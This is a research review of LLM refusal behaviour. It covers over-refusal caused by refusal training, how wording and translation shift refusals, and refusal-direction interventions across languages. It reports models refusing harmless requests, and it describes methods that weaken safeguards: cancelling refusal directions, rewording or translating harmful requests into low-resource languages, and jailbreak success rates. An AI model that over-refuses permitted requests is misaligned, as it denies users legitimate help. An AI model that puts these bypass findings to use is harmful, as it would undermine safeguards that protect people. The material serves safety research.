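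To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests as harmless ones that kept as much of the content as possible, and checked that GPT-4o itself would answer them. They then made three further versions of each, progressively less like the original. They trained two models to refuse, with one fifth of the weight on refusals and the rest on ordinary answers. One was a Llama 3 model whose refusals other developers had removed, and the other was an ordinary Llama 2 chat model. These are the shares of harmless requests that the models refused before and after the training:

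| Version of the harmless request | Llama 3, uncensored (percent) | Llama 2 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6 → 71.4 | 22.2 → 66.9 |
| Same people, things and actions in new words | 3.2 → 70.6 | 16.6 → 66.1 |
| One element dropped | 3.2 → 64.3 | 14.9 → 62.3 |
| Any number of elements dropped | 2.0 → 45.4 | 3.2 → 31.7 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that refusals decline as the requests become less similar to the training examples. In the second row, new words with the same content lowered the refusal rate by less than one point, so this over-refusal passes the rewording test. The models had attached refusal to the wrong content rather than to particular words, and only removing content weakened it. In Llama 2, even dropping one element made no clear difference, since the training raised refusals by 45, 50, 47 and 29 points in the four rows.

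Single words also affect refusals. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless requests that a model had refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym not associated with harm. This lowered refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2. The models therefore fail the rewording test if the synonyms preserve the meaning, which language models checked but people did not. Most of the refusals remained after the swap, as one would expect if much of the cause lies in content that the synonym leaves in place. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) likewise found that alarming words increased refusals of harmless requests, with 59 percent refused when they contained such words and 8 percent when they did not. Every harmful request was refused with or without such words.

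A model can refuse a harmless request without classifying it as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that pushing a model's activations towards refusal tends to produce a refusal without reversing the model's classification of the request. Over-refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model's concept of harm is too broad.

Training on the contrast items reduces the problem. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 ordinary training examples with 248 harmless requests built from the triggers. In the Llama 3 model, refusals of ordinary user questions fell from 57 to 21 percent, still well above the 5 percent before any refusal training. Harmful answers on one benchmark rose from 1.4 to 8.0 percent. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the model trained with ordinary examples was almost useless, refusing 96 percent of school mathematics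 problems.

### The wording of the refusal

The examples above differ in their requests, but the replies in the training data matter too. A typical one opens with a stock apology and then explains why the request is harmful. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, kept the explanations as constant as they could and varied the rest. They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, then tested them on two sets of harmless requests with risky-sounding words and two sets of harmful requests. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

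| Reply to harmful requests in training | Harmless requests answered, two test sets (percent) | Harmful requests answered, two test sets (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39 and 41 | 2 and 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44 and 46 | 2 and 4 |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then explanation | 55 and 55 | 2 and 2 |
| Explanation with the refusal at the end | 60 and 54 | 2 and 4 |
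| Explanation only | 71 and 60 | 2 and 6 |

Removing the refusal sentence let the model answer many more harmless requests, but made it slightly less safe on one of the harmful sets. Surprisingly, a polite phrase with no hint of refusal (second row) caused most of the same unnecessary refusals, so the meaning of the opening sentence can't be the main cause. A fixed opening probably makes the first word of the reply a choice between two kinds of answer, and a single suspicious word in the request may be enough to determine which kind the model gives. Kim and Kim's analysis of 79 harmless requests supports this. They traced which words in the request most influenced the reply and sorted the results by hand. After training with stock refusals, the influential words were risky-sounding in 61 percent of cases and informative about the actual request in 9 percent. After training on explanations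 alone, they were informative in 99 percent.

Kim and Kim also tied the stock refusal to a single word in each of five training sets. Only the replies to requests containing the chosen word, such as "shoot" or "steal", opened with the refusal, about 51 of the 256 replies in each set. The model trained with "shoot" as the chosen word then answered 72 percent of harmless requests containing it, compared with 88 to 90 percent for the other four. The effect was similar for "steal" and "drug" and smaller for "kill". For "money", the share fell from 60 to 36 percent, but it also fell to 42 percent in the other four models, so most of the drop did not come from tying the refusal to the word.

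The model also answered more of the harmless requests when the explanation named the action the user had asked for (80 and 72 percent) than when it contained only the phrase "such a request" (66 and 60 percent). The model answered slightly more of the harmful requests as well, 4 and 5 percent compared with 3 and 2 percent.

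## Refusals measured over five versions of each request

Faghih and colleagues found that average scores on factual questions can hide how much a model's answers change with the wording. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested refusals for the same effect, with unusually careful controls, in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*.

### Fixed wordings and one judge

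They took 370 harmful requests from two public collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. The requests concerned physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violent wrongdoing, and each one had five versions:

- the original English;
- an English paraphrase, made by running the request through Google Translate into a distant language such as Japanese or Finnish and back;
- a Chinese translation, also from Google Translate;
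- a mixed version, in which a program kept the English sentence but put its noun phrases into Chinese;
- an indirect version, in which the model DeepSeek-V3 turned the request into an indirect or hypothetical question.

Many earlier studies asked the model under test to do the rewording, so their results mixed its skill at rewording with its safety. Safety-trained models also tend to refuse to reword harmful requests, or to distort them. Zhou and colleagues therefore sent the same 1,850 prompts, fixed in advance, to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0 and capped each answer at 256 tokens.

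Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every answer on two points: whether the model refused, and whether it gave usable harmful content. No Claude model was among the five under test. One person then labelled 185 of the answers without seeing the judge's labels. Zhou and colleagues measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where *p_o* is the share of answers on which two raters agree and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance. On harmful content, κ was 0.86 overall, 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for the mixed version. The judge was thus only slightly less reliable outside English.

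GPT-4o, used as a second judge, agreed less well with the first judge. The two gave the same verdict on 95.2 percent of 250 answers, but most of those answers were safe, so chance alone would produce about 85.3 percent agreement. That gives κ = (0.952 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or 0.67. The judges called 21 and 19 answers unsafe, and the agreement rate implies that they agreed on only 14 of these. Each judge therefore called safe between a quarter and a third of the answers that the other called unsafe.

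Judging errors matter more here than in a study of averages. If a judge randomly mislabelled 1 percent of safe answers as unsafe, each average would rise by about one percentage point, but about 4 percent of the requests with no real failure would be wrongly counted as failing in at least one of the four rewordings.

### Stable averages, different failures

The table shows the percentages of the 370 requests that produced usable harmful content. A request counts in the last column if any of its five versions produced such content.

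| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed | Indirect | Any version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 | 25.1 |

The Chinese version had the highest rate of unsafe responses for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, the paraphrase for GPT-4o, and the original for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 20 comparisons between a rewording and the original, six remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The only increase among those six was for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where the responses to 24 requests became unsafe and the responses to 2 became safe. Some of the other differences may be real, but the test would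 reliably detect only fairly lopsided changes.

Failure rates on the indirect versions are low partly because some of those versions lost the harmful intent. The judge also checked each rewording for this, and found that 92 to 94 percent of the paraphrases, translations and mixed versions kept the intent, but only 82 percent of the indirect ones did. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the indirect versions and also had the largest drop in failure rate on them, so its result there is the hardest to interpret.

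The last column, the study's main result, is the *union* of the failures, which counts a request if it failed in at least one version. This rate is 3.3 to 12.9 points higher than that of the worst single version. Depending on the model, 5.4 to 13.0 percent of the 370 requests were safe in the original version but failed in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 55 requests in the original version and on 103 in at least one of the five.

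Zhou and colleagues report that the confidence intervals for the gap between the union and the worst single version exclude zero for all five models. A positive gap is easy to achieve, because the union can't be smaller than the worst version, and a single request that fails only in another version makes it larger. The size of the gap matters more, and rewordings that changed the intent explain little of it. When Zhou and colleagues excluded those rewordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro's union fell only from 27.8 to 25.9 percent, and the unions for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 didn't change. However, the same judge rated intent and labeled safety, so a second judge might have excluded more rewordings.

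A union also depends on how many versions the tester tries. On average, one version exposed 53 percent of the requests that failed in any of the five, two exposed 73 percent and three exposed 85 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on an average of 10.2 percent of requests per version and 27.8 percent in the union, so a single version exposed only 37 percent of the failed requests on average. These percentages apply only to this set of five. A sixth version could enlarge the union but not shrink it, so the unions here aren't comparable with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's best-of-20 rates for the past tense.

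### Fewer refusals without more harm

Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4 percent of the original requests and 58.6 percent of the Chinese versions, but harmful answers also fell, from 14.9 to 7.8 percent. Both rates fell because more answers neither refused nor helped. These made up at least 14 percent of the total in English and at least 34 percent in Chinese. A tester who counted only refusals would miss the drop in harmful answers and conclude that the model was less safe in Chinese.

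Some of these may be good answers, such as general information without instructions. The 256-token cap may have cut others off before they reached anything harmful, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. It may have affected Gemini 2.5 Pro more than the other models, since Gemini reasons before it answers and may have used some of its tokens on reasoning.

When a model handles a language badly, its answer can also be harmless because it misunderstood the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) asked models to summarise in English the goals of harmful requests. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2 percent of the goals from English requests, but only 10.0 to 48.4 percent from requests in four languages with little training text. Their average rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3 to 52.7 percent in those languages, which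 may largely reflect worse comprehension rather than better safety. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) adds that misunderstanding a request may also make a model refuse less often, without giving more harmful help. In that study, Gemini recovered the full content of only 70.4 percent of partly translated prompts.

Chinese is a major language for all five of Zhou's models, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the Gemini result. The mixed version is less natural, so a comprehension check on it would have been useful.

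### Repeating the original as a noise check

A model whose answers vary at random will fail on more requests in five tries than in one, even if all five prompts are identical. To measure this effect, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, still at temperature 0. The outputs still varied, since small numerical differences on the provider's servers can change them, and 98 percent of DeepSeek-V3's repeats differed in wording. But the safety label stayed the same for all 370 requests in both models.

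With no changes in 370 requests, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate extends to 1.0 percent. Rewording produced new failures on 9.2 percent of requests for GPT-4o-mini and 6.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3, so random variation in the answers can explain only a small part of these failures. The check also suggests that the judge gave consistent verdicts when two answers differed slightly. It would not detect a judging error specific to one version, such as a tendency to misread mixed-language answers as unsafe.

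This check didn't include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had by far the largest gap, at 12.9 points. Gemini may well be less stable than the two models checked, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, because small differences between runs have more steps in which to grow as it reasons. Until someone repeats the check on Gemini, its gap is less certain than the smaller gaps for the other two.

Noise is also absent only at temperature 0. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters the same prompts under different random seeds and temperatures, and collected 70,080 responses. Even without rewording, the decision to refuse changed for 18 to 28 percent of prompts, depending on the model. The paper recommends at least three samples per prompt. Since people normally use models at temperatures above 0, Zhou's unions probably understate how many requests would eventually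 draw a harmful answer.

A rewording study at ordinary temperatures would have to give both sides the same number of tries:

effect of wording = union over five versions − union over five repeats of the original.

Suppose a model fails on 15 percent of the original requests in a single run, on 20 percent in at least one of five repeats, and on 28 percent in at least one of five versions. Rewording then accounts for 8 points, the difference between 28 and 20. Comparing the five versions with the single run would give 13 points, but 5 of those come from repeating the request.

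### How far the failures overlap

If one internal judgement of harm controlled refusals in every version, the model should tend to fail on the same requests across versions. The published rates allow a rough test of this.

At one extreme, the model ranks the requests by harmfulness in the same order whatever the wording, and each version merely has a stricter or looser cut-off. The failures are then nested, and the union equals the highest single rate, which is 14.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the other extreme, failing in one version has no bearing on failing in another. The union is then 1 minus the probability that all five versions are safe:

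1 − (0.851 × 0.857 × 0.922 × 0.935 × 0.927) = 0.417.

The observed 27.8 percent lies about halfway between 14.9 and 41.7. The same calculation for all five models shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception:

| Model | Union if nested (percent) | Observed union (percent) | Union if independent (percent) | Distance from nested to independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 16.8 | 37.1 | 14 percent of the way |
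| GPT-4o | 7.0 | 12.4 | 25.9 | 29 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 20.5 | 52.6 | 14 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 27.8 | 41.7 | 48 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 57.9 | 13 percent |

In every model the failures overlap much more than they would by chance. Some requests are harder to refuse than others, and that alone can produce the overlap, so the overlap isn't enough to show a shared judgement of harm that is strong in four models and weaker in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

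Suppose that 32 percent of the requests are vulnerable, because they are borderline or because refusal training hardly covered their topics, and that the rest never fail. Suppose also that the five versions fail independently within the vulnerable group, in about 46, 44, 24, 20 and 23 percent of cases. The overall rates then match those observed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 28 percent of requests fail in at least one version, which is almost exactly the observed figure. The versions don't need to share a mechanism to produce this result. Separate refusal mechanisms for English and Chinese would produce it too if both had trouble with the same third of the requests.

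*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) uses a statistical model that can separate these influences. It estimates how robust each language model is in general, how hard each prompt is in any language, how hard each language is, and how much extra risk each prompt carries in a particular language. The data were 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in 10 languages. Twenty-two configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training text, which agrees with Zhou's finding that no version is always the worst. Native speakers confirmed that severe mistranslations caused some of the largest prompt-specific effects.

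Koyejo also found that safety across different types of harm varied mainly along one dimension, and concluded that models refuse them through a shared mechanism. That is plausible, but correlated scores are indirect evidence for it, because scores would also rise and fall together if some configurations had more safety training than others on every type of harm.

Incomplete overlap is also weak evidence against a shared judgement. The grammar experiments by Klerings and colleagues suggest that a model can represent harm equally well in several forms of a request and still respond to them differently. The overlap would also shrink if the cap cut answers short, rewordings lost the intent or the judge made mistakes, even if the model represented harm in the same way each time.

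The way Zhou and colleagues made the versions may have the opposite effect. Three of the four rewordings came from Google Translate, so they could resemble one another more than rewordings from separate tools would, and fail together more often. A language model wrote the indirect versions, which added between 1.1 and 4.6 points of new failures to the original in the three models for which the paper gives figures. The shared tool therefore doesn't explain the whole effect, but the positions in the table could have been quite different with another set of rewordings.

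### Harmless prompts under the same rewording

Zhou and colleagues checked whether rewording simply makes models less cautious by putting 250 harmless prompts through the same procedure. The prompts came from XSTest, a collection designed to reveal over-refusal. The table compares new failures in the two directions, each as a share of all prompts of that kind.

| Model | Harmful requests, newly unsafe (percent) | Harmless prompts, newly refused (percent) |
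|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.2 | 18.0 |

A general loss of caution would explain the first column but not the second. Rewording a request seems to shift the boundary between what a model answers and what it refuses, so that it answers some harmful requests and refuses some harmless ones. The change made by refusal training is therefore not invariant to wording, either for harmful requests or for their harmless counterparts.

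The two columns can't be compared more finely, because the harmful and harmless prompts cover different topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have more new refusals than new unsafe answers only because more of the XSTest prompts lie near the boundary between what it answers and what it refuses. Translation may also affect the two sets differently. Many XSTest prompts use an alarming word such as "kill" in a harmless sense, and a machine translation can pick the violent sense, which might make a refusal reasonable. The paper gives its intent-preservation rates only for the harmful requests.

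A union is also a harsher score for over-refusal than for unsafe compliance. Someone who wants harmful content can try several wordings and needs only one to work, so the union measures the risk fairly directly. A user whose harmless question is refused can also reword it, and loses a little time. For harmless prompts, the average refusal rate over the versions is closer to what users experience.

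### What current safety reports measure

Newer models have replaced all five that Zhou and colleagues tested, and current models probably fail less often. Even so, the original wording could still miss a large share of their failures. The two GPT models had the lowest failure rates on the original wording, but the share of requests on which they failed in at least one of the five versions was more than twice as high for both.

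The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports results for harmful and harmless requests in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin Chinese. Without a system prompt, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67 percent of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer app, it gave harmless responses to 99.53 percent of the harmful requests and refused 0.34 percent of the harmless ones. The grading was deliberately strict, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but still included procedural detail.

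These rates pool all seven languages. If every language had the same requests and the same 5.33 percent failure rate, between 5.33 and 37 percent of requests could fail in at least one language. The low figure applies if the same requests fail in every language, and the high figure if no request fails in more than one. Separate averages for each language wouldn't show how much the failures overlap. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences between the seven languages, but Zhou's averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash were also nearly equal in the original, Chinese and mixed versions.

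The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, in longer conversations, Anthropic's reviewers found the model somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor, Mythos 5, to framings that seemed to legitimise a harmful request, such as presenting it as an academic or historical exercise. These framings resemble the indirect versions, but they also change the apparent purpose of the request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower rate of harmless responses than for Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. It also reports few refusals of harmless requests.

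Developers sometimes repeat identical prompts. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes a test of Claude Haiku 5.5 as a coding agent on 61 prohibited requests, each run ten times. The model refused in 84.3 percent of runs. That average is possible whether few or most of the requests ever get past the model. If it refused about 51 of the requests every time and the other ten never, 16 percent of the requests would get past it. If each request had the same 84.3 percent chance of being refused on every run, 82 percent would get past it at least once in ten runs.

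Other current results come from deliberate attacks. OpenAI reports that in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. For chemical weapons, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a single attack succeeds as 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. An attack may add a false context or manipulate the model over several turns, so these figures are weak evidence of whether a model treats two plain wordings of a request alike.

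*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, December 2026) introduced an index that is the closest current counterpart to Zhou's harmless control. It scores models on harmful and harmless requests of the same harm type, which avoids some of the mismatch between HarmBench and XSTest. One of its five parts tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The score averages refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Like the pooled rates in the system cards, it can't show how often a model refuses a request in one wording and gives a harmful answer to the same request in another.

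## Refusals across languages and the shared refusal direction

Failure rates like those from the five-version test can't show whether a model judges harm separately in each language or has one refusal mechanism that some languages trigger less reliably. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined models' internals and found evidence for a shared mechanism, although refusal rates differed greatly between languages.

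### The same requests in 14 languages

They used Google Translate to put 572 harmful English requests into 13 other languages and gave every version to three models. They then translated the answers back into English and had a classifier called WildGuard decide which were refusals. Any other answer counts as compliance. These are the percentages of requests with which the models complied, for seven of the languages:

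| Model | English | German | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 11.9 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 16.3 | 14.9 | 22.2 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Yoruba is a West African language with tens of millions of speakers but little text online. From these figures alone, a tester would conclude that refusal training had worked in English and German, had partly worked in Japanese and had mostly failed in Yoruba.

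### One direction for every language

A *refusal direction* is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Earlier work in English found that removing the component of the activations along this direction suppresses refusals, and that strengthening it produces them. The direction therefore affects the model's behavior, as well as being readable by a probe.

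Wang and colleagues took the direction from English prompts and cancelled it while the models processed requests in the other languages. Compliance rose in all of them, including Yoruba, where Gemma's rate went from 57 to 87 percent. Directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well. Strengthening the direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages, though Gemma still complied with 28 percent of the Yoruba requests. General damage to the models doesn't explain the loss of refusals, because in English, cancelling the direction cut Llama's refusal rate from 99 to 2 percent but lowered its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, by only half a point.

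This intervention transfers easily across languages, whereas factual edits mostly did not. Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the refusal directions of different languages being nearly parallel. If two directions have a cosine similarity of *c*, cancelling one leaves √(1 − c²) of the other's length. That is 44 percent at c = 0.9 and 87 percent at c = 0.5, so the transfer depends on close alignment.

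Each language's refusal direction was computed only from harmful prompts that the model was likely to refuse. The fact that these directions are parallel therefore shows that when a model refuses in Korean, it does so in much the same way as in English. It is weaker evidence about the Korean requests that the model answered.

### Recognising harm and refusing

To explain those failures, Wang and colleagues compared the activations for harmful and harmless requests. The two kinds formed clearly separate groups in English but less distinct ones in other languages, where the harmful requests that a model had answered lay between the groups. On this account, the languages share a refusal mechanism, but harmful requests don't trigger it in a language where the model separates them poorly from harmless ones.

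This implies that the model first recognises harm and then refuses. The same failure can arise at either stage. In an invented example, a model gives every request a harm score and refuses if the score is above 6. Scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.

| | English | Weak recognition | Shifted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of harmful requests | 10 | 4 | 4 |
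| Average score of harmless requests | 0 | 3 | −6 |
| Harmful requests refused (percent) | 98 | 16 | 16 |
| Harmless requests refused (percent) | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Harmful and harmless requests refused with a lower cut-off (percent) | – | 98 and 93 (cut-off 0) | 99 and 1 (cut-off −1) |

In the last two columns, the model refuses equally few harmful requests. Lowering the cut-off fixes this when the scores are shifted, because the model already separates harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but when recognition is weak it makes the model refuse nearly everything. A model could also fail to refuse a harmful request whose score has passed the cut-off, if something later prevented the refusal.

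*Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, reports two kinds of failure. In some cases the model has a usable representation of harm, but it is too weak along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In others the representation of harm itself collapses.

### At which stage the models fail

The measurements support weak recognition less well than Wang and colleagues suggest. They measured how separate the groups were with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group and is higher when the separation is clearer. For Llama the score was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. Yet Llama complied with 83 percent of requests in Yoruba and 3.5 percent in German, so it failed far more often in the language with the better separation. Qwen showed the same reversal, and only Gemma had its lowest score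 in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues reply that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the score even if the groups are close together. That may be right, but then the score isn't good evidence for their explanation either.

Wang and colleagues took activations from the tokens between the end of the user's request and the start of the reply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that activations at the end of that stretch mainly reflect what the model is about to do. Activations there for a harmful request that the model will answer resemble those for a harmless one, but at the last token of the request itself they still resemble those for other harmful requests. The in-between position of the answered requests could therefore be a result of the failure to refuse rather than its cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis lies "downstream"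 of the point where the model identifies harm.

The same researchers also found that pushing activations towards refusal generally leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. They tested this by appending to harmless instructions a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. Pushing along a harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". The harmfulness direction also varied more between types of risk than the refusal direction did.

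Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied this question in multilingual refusals. They tested the same three models in 23 languages, sorted by share of web text. On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in the ten languages with the most text and 43.9 percent in the six with the least. They computed a harmfulness direction from the first group and scored requests in every language along it. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85 percent of the time, including several cases where the model rarely refused. But harmful requests in the low-resource languages had lower scores on average, which resembles the shifted scores in the example.

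The harmless prompts in this study and in Wang's were ordinary instructions from a general dataset. A direction that tracked crime as a topic, or alarming words, could separate these prompts from requests for criminal help without representing harm. The probe that Klerings and colleagues trained had to tell harmful requests from similar harmless ones, and did only modestly well.

Aziz and colleagues also tried to repair the failures. They trained a classifier on the activations, adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language, and strengthened the harmfulness direction whenever the classifier labelled a request harmful. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9 to 67.2 percent, and refusals of harmless ones from 9.9 to 12.7 percent. If shifted scores were the whole problem, the first figure should have come closer to 87.9. The remaining failures divide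 as follows:

| Model | Classifier labelled the request harmless (percent of remaining failures) | Classifier labelled it harmful, but the model still didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32 | 68 |

The three models evidently fail in different ways on the same requests. In Amharic, the classifier correctly labelled 84 percent of the harmful requests for Qwen, yet Qwen did not refuse 52 percent of all harmful requests even with the direction strengthened. The title's claim that these are action failures fits Qwen best. It fits Gemma less well, though the classifier missing a harmful request doesn't prove that Gemma lacked the information.

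Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, used a better contrast, pairing each harmful request with a similar harmless one. They studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for Indian languages, in English and five of those languages. In the middle of the network, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was almost perpendicular to these harm directions. Strengthening the harm direction throughout the reply made the model refuse 65 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4 percent of the harmless ones. Strengthening a random direction by the same amount had about a fifth of the effect on harmful requests.

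Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap between languages is not a failure to detect harm. Their figures support a milder claim, because the difference between harmful and harmless activations was only about 60 to 65 percent as large in the Indian languages as in English, and a probe was about 7 points less accurate. They also found differences between languages in the later layers of Sarvam-30B, which sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks called experts. For each language, they listed the ten experts whose use was most closely related to harm. The English and Indian lists shared 5 to 7 experts in the middle layers but at most 2 in the last layer. Languages can therefore share a direction in one part of a network even when later steps differ.

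*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, reporting that prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the model's English representation of safety. But its evidence is correlational, whereas the experiments that strengthen a direction show an effect on behaviour.

### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Wang's claim of universality applies to "safety-aligned" languages, those in which a model already refuses reliably. A direction taken from Yoruba prompts transferred poorly to most other languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B to test whether Yoruba was a special case. The model complied with 5 percent of harmful requests in English, 25 percent in Belarusian, 88 percent in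 Bashkir and 92 percent in Tajik.

When compliance is already 92 percent, cancelling a refusal direction can't raise it by much. Ivanova therefore measured how much of the remaining room each direction closed:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before).

A value of 1 means that no refusals remain, and a negative value means that refusals increased. Her published compliance rates give these values:

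| Direction taken from | Effect in English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.9 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language. That is too strong for Tajik, whose direction closed 63 percent of the gap to full compliance in Belarusian. The large negative values in the Bashkir row make the effect look bigger than it is, since compliance in Bashkir fell only from 88 to 72 percent.

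The first row is the most relevant to whether the languages share a representation. Removing the English direction eliminated most of the few refusals that the model still gave in Bashkir and Tajik, and strengthening it cut compliance to 41 percent in Bashkir and 43 percent in Tajik. The refusal mechanism is therefore available in both languages. A direction computed from Bashkir prompts may fail simply because those prompts rarely trigger refusal, so the difference between the averages mostly reflects other things. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer where Ivanova measured it. A tester who looked only at that angle would wrongly conclude that English and Bashkir share no refusal mechanism.

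### Translation, comprehension and the judge

Machine translation could cause some of these gaps by making the harmful intent less clear. Wang and colleagues translated their prompts back into English and scored how closely the meaning matched the original, out of 100. Yoruba scored 72, Thai 82 and most European languages close to 90. Aziz and colleagues ran a similar check on prompts from the same translation service and got 92 for Yoruba, so the score depends heavily on the details of the check. But translation quality can't explain the differences among better-resourced languages. Korean and Arabic had nearly equal scores in Wang's check (84 and 85), but Llama complied almost five times as often in Korean.

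Poor comprehension is a more serious problem for Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen refused 43.5 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and 39.8 percent of harmless ones, so whether a request was harmful made little difference. Many of these refusals may just say that the model didn't understand. Other confused answers count as compliance, so Llama's 82.9 percent compliance rate doesn't measure how often it gave usable harmful answers.

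The choice of judge also changes the size of the gap. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their judge. Gemma's refusal rate was 31 points lower in Yoruba than in English by their count and 56 points lower by Wang's. For Llama the two gaps were closer, at 72 and 81 points. In a check of 600 answers, people counted 127 refusals and GPT-4o-mini counted 146, so its overcounting probably explains only a small part of the disagreement over Gemma. Back-translation could explain more. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared judging answers in the original language with judging them in English translation. The results agreed well for widely used languages but somewhat less well for Zulu, the lowest-resource language in the study. The gap between English and Yoruba is large under either judge, but its exact size is uncertain.

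### More than one refusal direction

Cancelling one direction removes most refusals, so they depend on it, but it may not be the whole mechanism. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of comparing averages. They found several directions that affect refusal independently of one another, and cones (regions spanned by several directions) in which every direction controls refusal.

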